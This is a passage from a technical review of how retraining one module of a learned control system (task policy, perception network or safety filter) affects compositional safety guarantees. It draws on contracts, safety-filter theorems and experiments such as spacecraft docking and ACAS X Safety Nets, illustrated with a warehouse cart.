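\Pr(\varphi_1 \text{ and } \varphi_2) \ \ge\ v_1 \, v_2 ,
$$

where $v_1$ is the lowest probability that controller 1 meets its contract, over all behaviours of component 2 that satisfy $\varphi_2$, and $v_2$ is the same with the roles reversed.

Under this theorem, developers can retrain a controller alone. The value $v_1$ already covers every neighbour that keeps its contract, so after retraining controller 2 they need to recompute only $v_2$. But the bound shrinks as the system grows. If the product of these values extends to sixteen components, each with a value of 99%, the bound for the whole system is 85%.

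The experiments covered two agents that had to swap places on a small grid without colliding, the heating of sixteen rooms arranged in a circle, and the nine traffic lights. Training on a laptop took 10 minutes for each of the first two and 100 minutes for the traffic lights. The agents on the grid learned to swap places reliably. But because each problem was symmetric, Kazemi and colleagues trained one controller and used it everywhere. No controller had a neighbour from a different training run, so the experiments didn't test separate retraining, although the theorem supports it. The team also estimated success by simulating the finished system, which measures performance with the actual neighbours rather than the worst ones allowed.

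In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) write contracts for controllers that run one after another. Their system crosses a labyrinth, with a separate learned policy for each room. The contract for policy $c$ requires that, from every state in an entry set $I_c$, the policy reaches one of a set of exit states within a time limit with probability at least $p_c$. The exit states of one policy must lie inside the entry set of the next.

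The probability of completing a fixed route is then at least the product of the $p_c$ along it. The proof is by induction over rooms. Any exit state a policy reaches is an entry state for the next policy, which succeeds from there with at least its stated probability. Developers can retrain the policy for one room alone, provided the new version meets the same contract. Checking whether the contract covers every interaction is unusually easy here, because only one policy acts at a time and only the state at the handover carries over to the next. The cart's perception network, task policy and filter all act at every timestep, so the method doesn't transfer to them directly.

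In one experiment, the system had to reach the goal without touching lava with at least 95% probability. The shortest route passed through a room whose policy needed to succeed 97% of the time but reached only 88% after using up its training budget. The planning algorithm switched to a longer route without lava and trained the policies for it, which brought the whole system above 95%. The predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones.

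Another experiment comes closer to separate retraining. Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four different labyrinths and trained on them in turn. In the second labyrinth, the system reused two existing policies and trained one new one, and its measured success matched the prediction. The fourth needed no training, and before the system had taken a step there, the method predicted that it would meet the 95% requirement.

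The contracts refer to the worst entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimated each $p_c$ from 300 runs that started from random entry states, which gives an average. They acknowledge that these are rough estimates of the true lower bound. Retraining can cause failures that these averages don't reveal. Suppose a policy always succeeds from 95% of its entry states and always fails from the rest, so its estimate is 95%. If developers retrain the policy for the room before it, and the new version always exits into the bad 5%, the system always fails, even though every estimate is as good as before. The cart had the same problem with unsafe proposals.

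*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random runs with a certificate for each policy, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is at most 1 in the entry states and at least $\lambda$ in the unsafe states, and on average it falls at every step until the system reaches its target. A number that tends to fall is unlikely to climb from 1 to $\lambda$, so the probability of failure is at most $1/\lambda$. The paper proves a somewhat tighter bound. Both bounds hold for every entry state, so they remain valid if retraining the policy for an earlier room changes where in the entry set the system arrives. Only the retrained policy needs a new certificate.

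These guarantees were low in practice. In a nine-room environment with random disturbances, the certificate for one move between rooms guaranteed 72.3% and the certificate for a possible next move guaranteed 72.2%, giving a combined guarantee of 52%. Without splitting the task, the method found no guarantee. The method also requires a mathematical model of the robot's motion and of the disturbances, which the cart's developers may not have.

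*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends this work to teams of robots with different abilities. A contract specifies a subtask, its place in the order of the team's task, a time limit, a required probability of success, and how to choose what happens next. The success probability is again the worst case over every state in which the preceding event has happened, whichever policy brought it about. Klukas and Neary prove that if each component satisfies its contract, the combination satisfies the combined contract. Replacing one component with another that satisfies the same contract therefore doesn't require re-examining the whole task.

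In the main example, a chess king, rook and knight press plates in a maze to open gates until the king can reach a throne. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at its first plate only 1% of the time, so the algorithm chose another path and reassigned several subtasks. By 2.75 million steps, every subtask the team needed had an estimated success rate of at least 98%. In three other environments, the method reached 100% success in its final evaluations, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The reassignments happened during training, so they are weaker evidence about replacing a policy in a finished team.

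The proof requires that only one subtask run at a time and that idle robots not interfere with it. The pieces in the maze can share a square, so an idle one never blocks another, but a parked cart can block a warehouse aisle. Klukas and Neary also state that their success estimates come from trial runs and are not certified worst-case bounds. To certify them, developers would need a bound that holds across the whole entry set.

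### Contracts around a perception network

A contract for perception is harder to write, because nobody can define mathematically what an image of a red light looks like. In their work on the braking car, Păsăreanu and colleagues use a partial contract. They group similar training inputs into clusters and use a verification tool to check that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre. For a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, they verified 177 such regions. For 52 of these, they proved only that the network avoids particular wrong outputs. While the system runs, a guard has to detect inputs outside the verified regions and trigger a safe response. If developers retrain the network, they have to verify the regions again and update the guard, but the proof about the brakes remains valid.

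Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work in the opposite direction, deriving the contract from the rest of the system. They studied an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

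Their algorithm takes a model of the controller and the aircraft, allows the network to output anything, and rules out every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which a perception system satisfies if and only if the aircraft stays safe with it. This is the strongest form of evidence about every possible partner, because it covers all safe networks. The assumption also tolerates harmless errors. If the aircraft is far to one side and turned further that way, the network's estimate may put it near the centre line, provided the direction of the turn is right, because the controller gives the same steering command in both cases.

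Developers can therefore retrain TaxiNet alone and check the new version against the same assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network satisfies the assumption, so they propose using the assumption to monitor the network's outputs. The aircraft's true position isn't available to the monitor, which has to use a stricter version based only on the network's estimates. In their model, the monitor would keep the aircraft safe. But the probability that the network would violate the stricter version at some point, forcing the monitor to intervene, approached 1 as the journey grew longer, for both a more accurate and a less accurate network.

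If the developers retrained the controller, they would have to recompute the assumption, because it depends on the controller. They would then have to check the perception network against the new assumption, even though that network hadn't changed. The algorithm took only 82 seconds with the most detailed model, which had 92,709 states, but the taxiing controller was a short list of rules. If the controller were a neural network, the developers would first need a finite model of it.

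Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that such contracts can't quantify how safe the system is when a network doesn't meet them. Their alternative is to describe the camera and network by a table of probabilities. Let $\alpha(y \mid s)$ be the probability that the network outputs $y$ when the true state is $s$, estimated from labelled images. If $g$ is the controller and $f$ the physics of the machine, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

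$$
P(s, s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(y \mid s)\,\big[f(s, g(y)) = s'\big],
$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. From these probabilities, a standard tool computes the chance of ever reaching an error state.

This formula accounts for the modules separately. If developers retrain the network, they measure $\alpha$ again, but if they retrain the controller, they can insert the new $g$ and recompute without collecting new images. This works even if the new controller visits some states more often than the old one, because $\alpha$ has a separate entry for each state. The cart's developers could similarly measure their filter's miss rate $m_k$ once in each part of the warehouse, then measure only $u_k$ for each new task policy.

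The method requires that the images taken in a given state stay the same on average. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier analysis of this type, explicitly assumes that the distribution of the network's inputs does not change over time. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. A table built from equal numbers of both would show about 73%, which is much too optimistic for an aircraft that taxis at night. They therefore build a separate table for each lighting condition and derive a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark periods.

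Engineers can anticipate differences in lighting, but a retrained task policy may change the images in ways that the state does not include. For example, it may drive faster, so that the same position now produces blurred pictures. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that could help detect this. After building a model of perception from sample runs and proving a safety guarantee from it, the method checks whether the guarantee still holds in the setting where the system will operate. For the cart, developers would record new runs with task policy 2 and compare the perception errors in each state with the old table. They would still need these runs, but they might not have to rebuild the table.

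## What happens when the task policy is retrained and the safety module stays fixed?

Routes change more often than cameras, so the cart's developers will probably retrain the task policy more than any other module. They would like to keep the same safety filter each time. Hsu and colleagues' theorem allows this if the filter makes no mistakes, and a later theorem shows that such a filter need not reduce performance. Learned filters do make mistakes, so how much a new task policy matters depends on what the filter learned to estimate and where its training data came from.

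### A filter that makes no mistakes

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of failure states that the machine must avoid with certainty. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some action is certain to keep the machine inside the set. The largest safe set, written $\Omega^*$, is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. For the braking car, it consists of all states with $v^2 \le 2d$, provided that the car's maximum deceleration is one unit. From any state outside $\Omega^*$, every policy has some chance of failing.

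An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of these actions. A perfect filter $\phi$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to carry out, with two properties:

$$
\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).
$$

The filter never lets a dangerous action through, and it never changes a safe one. A filter that held the car to half its permitted speed would also stop every dangerous action, but it would change some safe ones.

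Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The task policy proposes $a$, the environment carries out $\phi(s,a)$, and the policy receives the reward for the action carried out. Their Theorem 1 has three parts:

- Whatever sequence of task policies a learning algorithm produces, the machine never leaves $\Omega^*$.
- If the algorithm converges in ordinary environments with fixed physics and bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered one.
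- If a policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then that policy, run through the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

The first part follows by induction, because each filtered action leads from a state in $\Omega^*$ to another state in $\Omega^*$. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary environment with fixed physics and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it. For the third, compare the equations that define the best achievable value in the filtered environment and among safe policies:

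$$
V(s) = \max_{a}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big].
$$

As $a$ runs through all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones, because the first property makes every output safe and the second makes every safe action an output. The two right-hand sides are therefore equal for any $V$. Because of the discount $\gamma$, each equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal too. Only this part of the proof needs the second property, so a filter that blocks some safe actions can still keep the machine safe, but it may reduce performance.

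The phrase "whatever sequence of task policies" covers every version that training passes through and every later release, so the filter's evidence applies to any task policy it is paired with. Oh and colleagues write that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of task policies, as long as the physics and the failure states stay the same.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time, that every run starts in $\Omega^*$, and that the physics is fixed. A new task policy can come with a change that breaks one of these assumptions. If the developers retrain the policy so that the cart can carry heavier goods, for instance, the added weight increases the braking distance and shrinks the largest safe set. The theorem also assumes that the filter acts on the true state, but the cart's filter has only the perception network's estimates.

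### Two filters built from the same networks

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on Safety Gymnasium, a public set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the first task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the second, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The car's sensors returned 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second. Both were far too many for the exact method, so the researchers trained a safety value function and a backup policy and made two filters from them.

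The value-based filter lets the backup policy act if the learned value function returns too low a value. The rollout-based filter simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy for up to 100 steps. It accepts the action if the car comes almost to a halt without a collision, since a halted car stays safe.

In five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two comparison methods, which had no filter. With either filter, the final policies earned at least as much reward as those trained with the comparison methods. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than the one trained with the value-based filter.

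Learning errors affect the filters differently. If the backup policy is poor, the simulated car fails to stop in time and the rollout-based filter rejects the action, which reduces performance but not safety. If the other filter's value function is wrong, a dangerous action can reach the motors. The rollout-based filter runs a new check on each proposed action, so it does not matter which task policy proposed it. But the filter needs an accurate simulation and a known safe state. In a warehouse, the simulation would also have to predict where people walk.

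The value-based filter also depended on the task policies through its threshold. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the ones with the highest reward and the fewest violations, which were 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task. They measured reward and violations with particular policies, so a new policy might need a different threshold.

### Whose risk does a safety critic estimate?

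The safety critic in Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) estimates risk for the task and backup policies combined, because its training target includes the combined policy's next action, $a'$. A new task policy therefore changes the risk the critic should estimate, even if the physics, the backup policy and the threshold stay the same.

Suppose an action takes the cart to the mouth of the new aisle. Task policy 1 always drives past, and its chance of a later collision is 1%. Task policy 2 turns in, and its chance of a later collision is 20%, even with the filter running. Ignoring the discount, the correct value for the action is 0.01 with task policy 1 and 0.2 with task policy 2. If the threshold is 0.1, a critic trained with task policy 1 accepts the action, even though it should reject it now that task policy 2 drives the cart. The critic can make this error even if it was perfectly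 accurate for task policy 1. Conversely, a critic trained with a careless policy may block actions that a careful policy could follow up safely.

Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by updating the critic throughout task training. They also tested the system without those updates, in a simulation where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others. Skipping the pretraining of the critic and backup policy greatly lowered the ratio of successes to violations. Pretraining both and then freezing them lowered it much less, even though the task policy went from untrained to competent in the meantime. The pretraining data may partly explain this, because they came from guiding the arm towards the same block with random disturbances. A policy for a different task might have moved into states that those data didn't cover.

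Newer methods take the task policy out of the target. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a critic to approximate

$$
Q^{*}(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\Big\},
$$

where $h(s)$ is positive in unsafe states and measures how serious the violation is. The value of $Q^*$ is the worst violation that will occur if the machine takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. It depends only on the physics and on the definition of harm. In the aisle example, it would be the same for both task policies.

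Training data can still tie such a critic to one policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studied filters for robots that work from camera images. Such a filter usually learns from the movements of its own backup policy. If the backup policy never grasps a bag, the training data contain almost no examples of a robot dragging or lifting one, which are the actions the critic has to score later. In one test, a robot arm held an open bag of sweets and tried to lift it unsafely. With a critic trained only on the backup policy's data, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

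The remedy is to take half of the critic's training data from the task policy, which reduced the violations. In a further test, a camera-based task policy spilled the sweets in 62% of trials without a filter and in none of 60 trials with the improved filter. But the method assumes that the task policy doesn't change while the critic trains. If the task policy were retrained separately, half of the critic's data would describe the old policy. The training target for that half also uses the task policy's next action, so the remedy brings back some of the dependence on the task policy that the newer target had removed.

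Zhang and colleagues train the filter on more varied data. They include random proposals as well as recorded ones, and let the backup policy control the system in some of the training runs. Leaving out the backup policy's runs reduced safety on a simple simulated system from 100% to about 84%, with large differences between training runs.

They also apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to their own design, but add that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller" because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. With the filter, it stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs (about two failures), compared with 80.37% without it. That is good performance for a robot of this complexity, but it was measured with one particular task policy, and a new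 policy would need its own test.

### Filters designed for any task policy

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter designed to work with any task policy. Its safety policy is trained on a separate reward that doesn't depend on the task. The policy earns up to one point for each step outside the unsafe region and incurs a penalty on entering it. The penalty grows over time to cancel the discount, so a distant but unavoidable failure still makes a state's value negative. In theory, a threshold of zero then separates states where failure can be avoided from those where it can't.

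The test that comes closest to separate retraining used a simulated car whose direct route to the goal led through a forbidden circle. The task policy stayed safe in 1.7% of episodes without the safety filter and in all of them with it. Sue and colleagues then put the same kind of filter around four policies that had played no part in training it. Three of them, including one that chose actions at random, had no violations. The fourth, trained with a common algorithm called PPO, was safe in 98.8% of episodes. Sue and colleagues attribute its failures to randomness in the policy and in the filter. A developer could not have predicted these failures from measurements on the other policies.

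These results also required a threshold of about 67 instead of zero. On a physical robot limb made of silicone, Sue and colleagues had to raise it to 90 because their simulator was inaccurate, and the filter became very conservative. They claim no guarantee when the learned values are imperfect. They also warn that a filter trained independently of the task can cause deadlock if safety and the task conflict.

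*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes how such a deadlock arises. Before task training begins, a critic learns from a robot that moves at random, and a backup policy then learns to reduce the critic's estimate. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot towards the obstacle and the backup policy drives it away. The robot then moves back and forth at the edge of the risky zone, sometimes even after both policies have finished training.

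This critic's target does include a policy, but it's the random one, which nobody will retrain. The critic estimates the risk of random driving, which doesn't depend on the task policy. The developers would still have to show that a limit on that risk protects a cart driven by a task policy. A random driver seldom keeps up a high speed for long, so the critic's training data may include few fast approaches to a shelf.

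To reduce the deadlocks, Wang and colleagues give the task policy an extra reward for proposing actions similar to the backup policy's when the risk is high. More commonly, developers train the task policy with the filter running, so that it learns which routes the filter blocks. By the theorem, this leads to the best safe policy if the filter is perfect. Otherwise, the policy may also learn which dangerous routes the filter fails to block.

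### Does a new policy learn to use the filter's mistakes?

Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 dangerous short cuts and the filter fails to block 10 of them. A policy that tries these short cuts at random gets 1% of them past the filter. If the developers then train a policy for speed with the filter running, training favours those 10, because they save time and may not cause a collision on most trips, while blocked short cuts save no time. The share of dangerous proposals that get through could rise from 1% towards 100% without any change to the filter.

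The reward affects how strong this pull is. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a violation ended the episode, so the car lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. This gives a policy an incentive to avoid the filter's mistakes as well as its own. If collisions don't reduce the reward during training, only the filter works to prevent them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. One of their simulated systems moves along a line and has to stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward is highest two units away, so a policy that pursues the reward will keep pressing against the limit. They froze a learned filter and trained a task policy through it. The combination was safe in 99.98% of runs, compared with 100% when the filter and policy were trained together. In the car-and-circle task from Safety Gymnasium, both arrangements were 100% safe, and reward was only slightly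 lower with the frozen filter.

So the policies drifted little, if at all, towards the filter's errors. But each new policy had the same task as the policy the filter had trained with, so it probably visited similar states. Giving the cart new routes would be a harder test. The procedure also selected the safest of three late versions from each training run, which could hide some drift.

The same experiments also show how far a policy can exploit a systematic error in a filter. Zhang and colleagues trained policies through a fixed, hand-designed filter that ignores the machine's limited acceleration. Such a filter caps the speed at a chosen multiple of the distance to the boundary.

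| Filter on the one-dimensional system | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained together with the policy | 100% | −220.6 |
| Learned, then frozen | 99.98% | −221.1 |
| Hand-designed, multiple of 0.5 | 99.95% | −241.4 |
| Hand-designed, multiple of 3 | 0% | −187.5 |

With a multiple of 3, the filter permits a speed of 1.5 at half a unit from the boundary. The machine can brake at one unit of deceleration, so it needs $1.5^2/2 = 1.125$ units to stop, more than twice the distance it has. The policy trained through this filter broke the limit every time and earned the highest reward in the table. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained their own filter with a quarter of the usual weight on safety, almost no runs were safe and the reward rose.

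These results don't isolate the effect of drift, because any policy trained on this reward might have got past the same filters. Isolating it would require comparing the share of dangerous proposals that a frozen filter misses early in a policy's training with the share it misses later. None of these experiments reports that comparison, and none repeatedly retrains a policy through one frozen filter, as the cart's developers would. The evidence suggests that an accurate filter can still work with a new policy on the same task. It gives much less reason for confidence when the filter has a consistent weakness and the reward pushes the policy towards it.

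### A table of one network's mistakes

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers have built a safety module that is a list of the controller's mistakes. The collision avoidance system ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or turn. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space, but the networks get some entries wrong.

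A Safety Net corrects those errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two of them for simplified, open-source versions of the system. One gives advice on turning and uses 40 small networks, each covering 53,792 situations. The other gives advice on climbing and descending and uses nine networks, each covering 4,053,465 situations. They ran each trained network on all of its situations and compared its advice with the original table. Where the two disagreed, they stored the correct advice in a small lookup table. In flight, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

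The turning networks were right in 99.65% of situations and the climbing networks in 97.77%. With their lookup tables, both systems give the correct advice in every listed situation. The turning system takes up 4.76 MiB and the climbing system 222.83 MiB, including the tables.

Now suppose the developers retrain one of the networks and keep the old lookup table. Let $E(N)$ be the set of situations in which network $N$ is wrong. The old table covers $E(N_1)$, so the combined system with the new network $N_2$ is wrong in

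$$
E(N_2) \setminus E(N_1),
$$

the situations in which the new network errs and the old one didn't. This set is empty only if the new network makes no new mistakes. A typical climbing network errs in about 90,000 situations. If its replacement errs in only 45,000, an ordinary accuracy test will rate it as better, yet up to 45,000 wrong answers may have no entry in the table. The old entries do no harm, since they still contain the correct advice, but the guarantee has gone.

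Training does not prevent this. Christensen and colleagues trained each design five times, and the size of the lookup table varied from run to run, so the networks can't all have made the same mistakes.

Rebuilding the table restores the guarantee. The developers run the new network on every situation again and store the disagreements. A program can do all of this without engineering judgement, because the list of situations is finite, the original table contains the right answer for each one, and the comparison doesn't depend on where the aircraft flies. The climbing system takes about 46 microseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, so all 36.5 million checks would take less than half an hour, compared with the 269 hours it took to train the networks. Even a bad network passes, but it needs a larger table, so the developers mainly have to check that the new table fits in memory. It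 makes sense to give the network and its table a single version number and always release them together.

Retraining doesn't change the guarantee's limits. The guarantee covers only the listed situations, and the system rounds anything in between to the nearest one. It ensures agreement with the original table, so any bad advice in that table remains. The simplified turning system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and a comparable grid for the full system would have over 10,000 times as many situations per network.

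The cart's developers could use the same method for a part with a small, fixed set of inputs and known correct outputs, but not for the safety critic, because nobody can list every situation in the warehouse or look up the true risk of each action.

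## What happens when the controller stays fixed and a module around it is retrained?

The cart's developers may instead keep task policy 1 and release 1, 1, 2 with a new filter, or 2, 1, 1 with a new perception network. The task policy still proposes the same actions when given the same estimates. But it was trained with the original filter correcting its proposals and the original perception network supplying its estimates, so it may have adapted to the quirks of both.

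### Why two perfect filters aren't interchangeable

The definition of a perfect filter doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Suppose task policy 1 proposes to drive the cart past a person at full speed. Filter 1 slows the cart as it passes, while filter 2 stops it. The cart is safe with either filter, but with filter 2 it waits until the person walks away. The theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees good performance only if the policy runs with the filter it trained with. Swapping one perfect filter for another therefore preserves safety but may reduce performance.

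While filter 1 was running, proposing full speed had the same effect as proposing a slow pass, because the filter changed full speed to a slow pass. Both proposals earned the same reward, so training did not favor the safe one. A policy trained this way can come to depend on its filter both to behave safely and to do its job.

### Testing 880 policies without their filters

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues measured this dependence. They trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, training arrangement and learning algorithm, then tested each policy with the filter on and off.

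In one task, the policy kept a pendulum upright. In the other two, it steered one spacecraft towards another in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so a spacecraft could stay within the filter's limit and still arrive too fast to dock.

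The four filters combined two ways of checking an action with two ways of correcting it. An explicit filter uses a safe set worked out in advance, while an implicit filter simulates the backup controller taking over. If a proposed action fails the check, a Simplex filter switches to the backup controller, while a minimal-correction filter makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. The pendulum experiments used only the implicit Simplex filter.

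Hamilton and colleagues compared five training arrangements:

- no filter
- no filter, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- a filter
- a filter and a penalty for each intervention
- a filter, with the corrected action entered in the training data in place of the policy's own proposal

The following success rates are for the implicit Simplex filter and PPO, one of the two learning algorithms.

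| Task | Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Filter | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Filter and penalty | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | Filter | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Filter | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |

The filter never had to intervene for the pendulum policies in the table. Their reward was highest when the pendulum was upright, far from the safety limit, so they learned to stay safe from the task alone. The docking policies were rewarded for closing the distance, and later rewards counted for less, which favoured approaching faster than the speed limit allowed. In 2D docking without a penalty, the filter intervened in an average of about 137 of 483 timesteps per episode.

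Pendulum policies could still become dependent on the filter. PPO policies trained on data that included the filter's corrected actions kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 timesteps with the filter on, but for an average of only 65 with it off.

Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. In the docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 per intervention and the reward for a successful docking was 1, so a hundred interventions cancelled a tenth of that reward. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

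Some policies came to depend on the filter and others didn't, even though they differed only in their random seeds. This can happen because filtered training may reward a safe and an unsafe proposal equally, so the policy's starting parameters and early exploration determine which one it learns. Developers who find that one policy does well without its filter therefore can't assume that the next one trained with the same settings will too.

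### Success can survive when safety doesn't

In 2D docking, turning off the filter lowered the success rate of a policy trained with the explicit Simplex filter and no penalty only from 85% to 83%. But without the filter, the spacecraft committed about 155 violations in an average episode of 230 timesteps. It approached too fast, then slowed down in time to dock. Developers who measured only task success would have concluded that the policy didn't need its filter.

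Policies trained with the same filter and a penalty succeeded 88% of the time with the filter on and 89% with it off, and committed only about 1.2 violations per episode with it off. The penalty worked less well with the explicit minimal-correction filter. Turning that filter off lowered success in 2D docking from 93% to 80% and led to about 153 violations per episode.

*CBF-RL* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared policies for a simulated robot moving among obstacles in 1,000 random environments. Policies trained with only a filter performed well while it was active and much worse without it. Training with both a filter and a safety reward produced policies that could reach the goal without a filter.

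Some researchers accept that filtered training makes a policy depend on its filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that this causes no problem if the filter also runs after training. That is true if the filter stays the same, but release 1, 1, 2 runs a different filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a policy doesn't inherit the guarantee of the filter it trained with. Its method alternates training steps that improve performance with steps that make the policy's own actions safer, so that the policy needs less correction.

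### Replacing a filter instead of removing it

The drop from 92% to 34% shows that the policy relied on the filter, so its performance could change if the filter did. But removing a filter is a much harsher change than retraining it, because a retrained filter should still block most of the same actions. The drop therefore doesn't predict what would happen to the cart with filter 2.

For task performance, though, a bad filter can be worse than none. Hamilton and colleagues also took policies trained with a safety penalty but no filter, and ran them with a filter. In seven of the eight combinations of docking task and filter tested with PPO, adding the filter changed the success rate by less than three percentage points. In the eighth, the implicit minimal-correction filter intervened at every timestep of 3D docking, and success fell from 80% to 3%. The filter itself was the problem, since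 policies trained with it did equally badly.

The other seven results suggest that a policy that already respects the safety limits can tolerate an unfamiliar filter, but they come from tasks in which nobody tries to push the machine into danger. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which two four-legged robots compete to reach a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a worst-case opponent, then trained a task policy with that filter running, and kept the filter in place after training. For comparison, they trained policies without a filter by four methods, then added the same filter.

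In the version of the game with one attacker and one defender, the results were as follows.

| How the policy learned | Win rate without filter | Win rate with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
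| Limit on violations at each update | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Filter running during training | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

The added filter lowered the win rate for three of the four methods and made three of the four safer. In the symmetric version, where both robots attack, it made all four safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. The policy trained with the filter had learned to avoid unnecessary interventions.

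The paper calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its experiment strongly supports training with a filter but doesn't test whether the filter has to be the same one, because the policy trained through the filter was never run with a different one. Safety also depended on the policy, since the same filter kept 87.9% of games safe with the policy trained through it but only 69% to 77% with the other policies.

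*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compares different filters, which is closer to the cart's situation. It uses robot policies that learned from demonstrations. A filter that pushes the robot aside can put it in situations the demonstrations never covered, where the policy's behaviour becomes unpredictable. The paper's filter keeps the robot on the path the policy chose. In tests that included three tasks with people and a physical robot, it achieved up to 68% higher task success than filters that react to each danger as it arises. So two filters designed for the same purpose can have very different effects on performance, though a retrained filter would usually differ less from its predecessor than these designs differ from each other.

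### How much can a new filter change?

The cart's developers can put a limit on the effect of filter 2 before they drive with it. Suppose they run the same trip twice, once with each filter, with the same starting point and the same random events. The two trips are identical until the filters return different actions for the first time. If the filters never differ during a trip, its outcome is the same with both. For any outcome, such as a collision or a late delivery, this gives

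$$
|p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}| \le d ,
$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of that outcome per trip, and $d$ is the probability that the filters differ at least once on a trip driven with filter 1. The developers can estimate $d$ by feeding recorded states and proposals from filter 1's trips into filter 2.

If the filters differ on 2% of trips, the rate of late deliveries can change by at most two percentage points. This bound is too loose for collisions, which must happen on far fewer than 2% of trips. But the developers can limit their simulations to the trips where the filters differ, starting each one at the first difference.

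When developers train filter 2 on new near misses, they also risk losing what filter 1 learned from the old ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in the filter's training data while the task policy changes. For the cart, developers would add the new near misses to the old data instead of replacing the old data.

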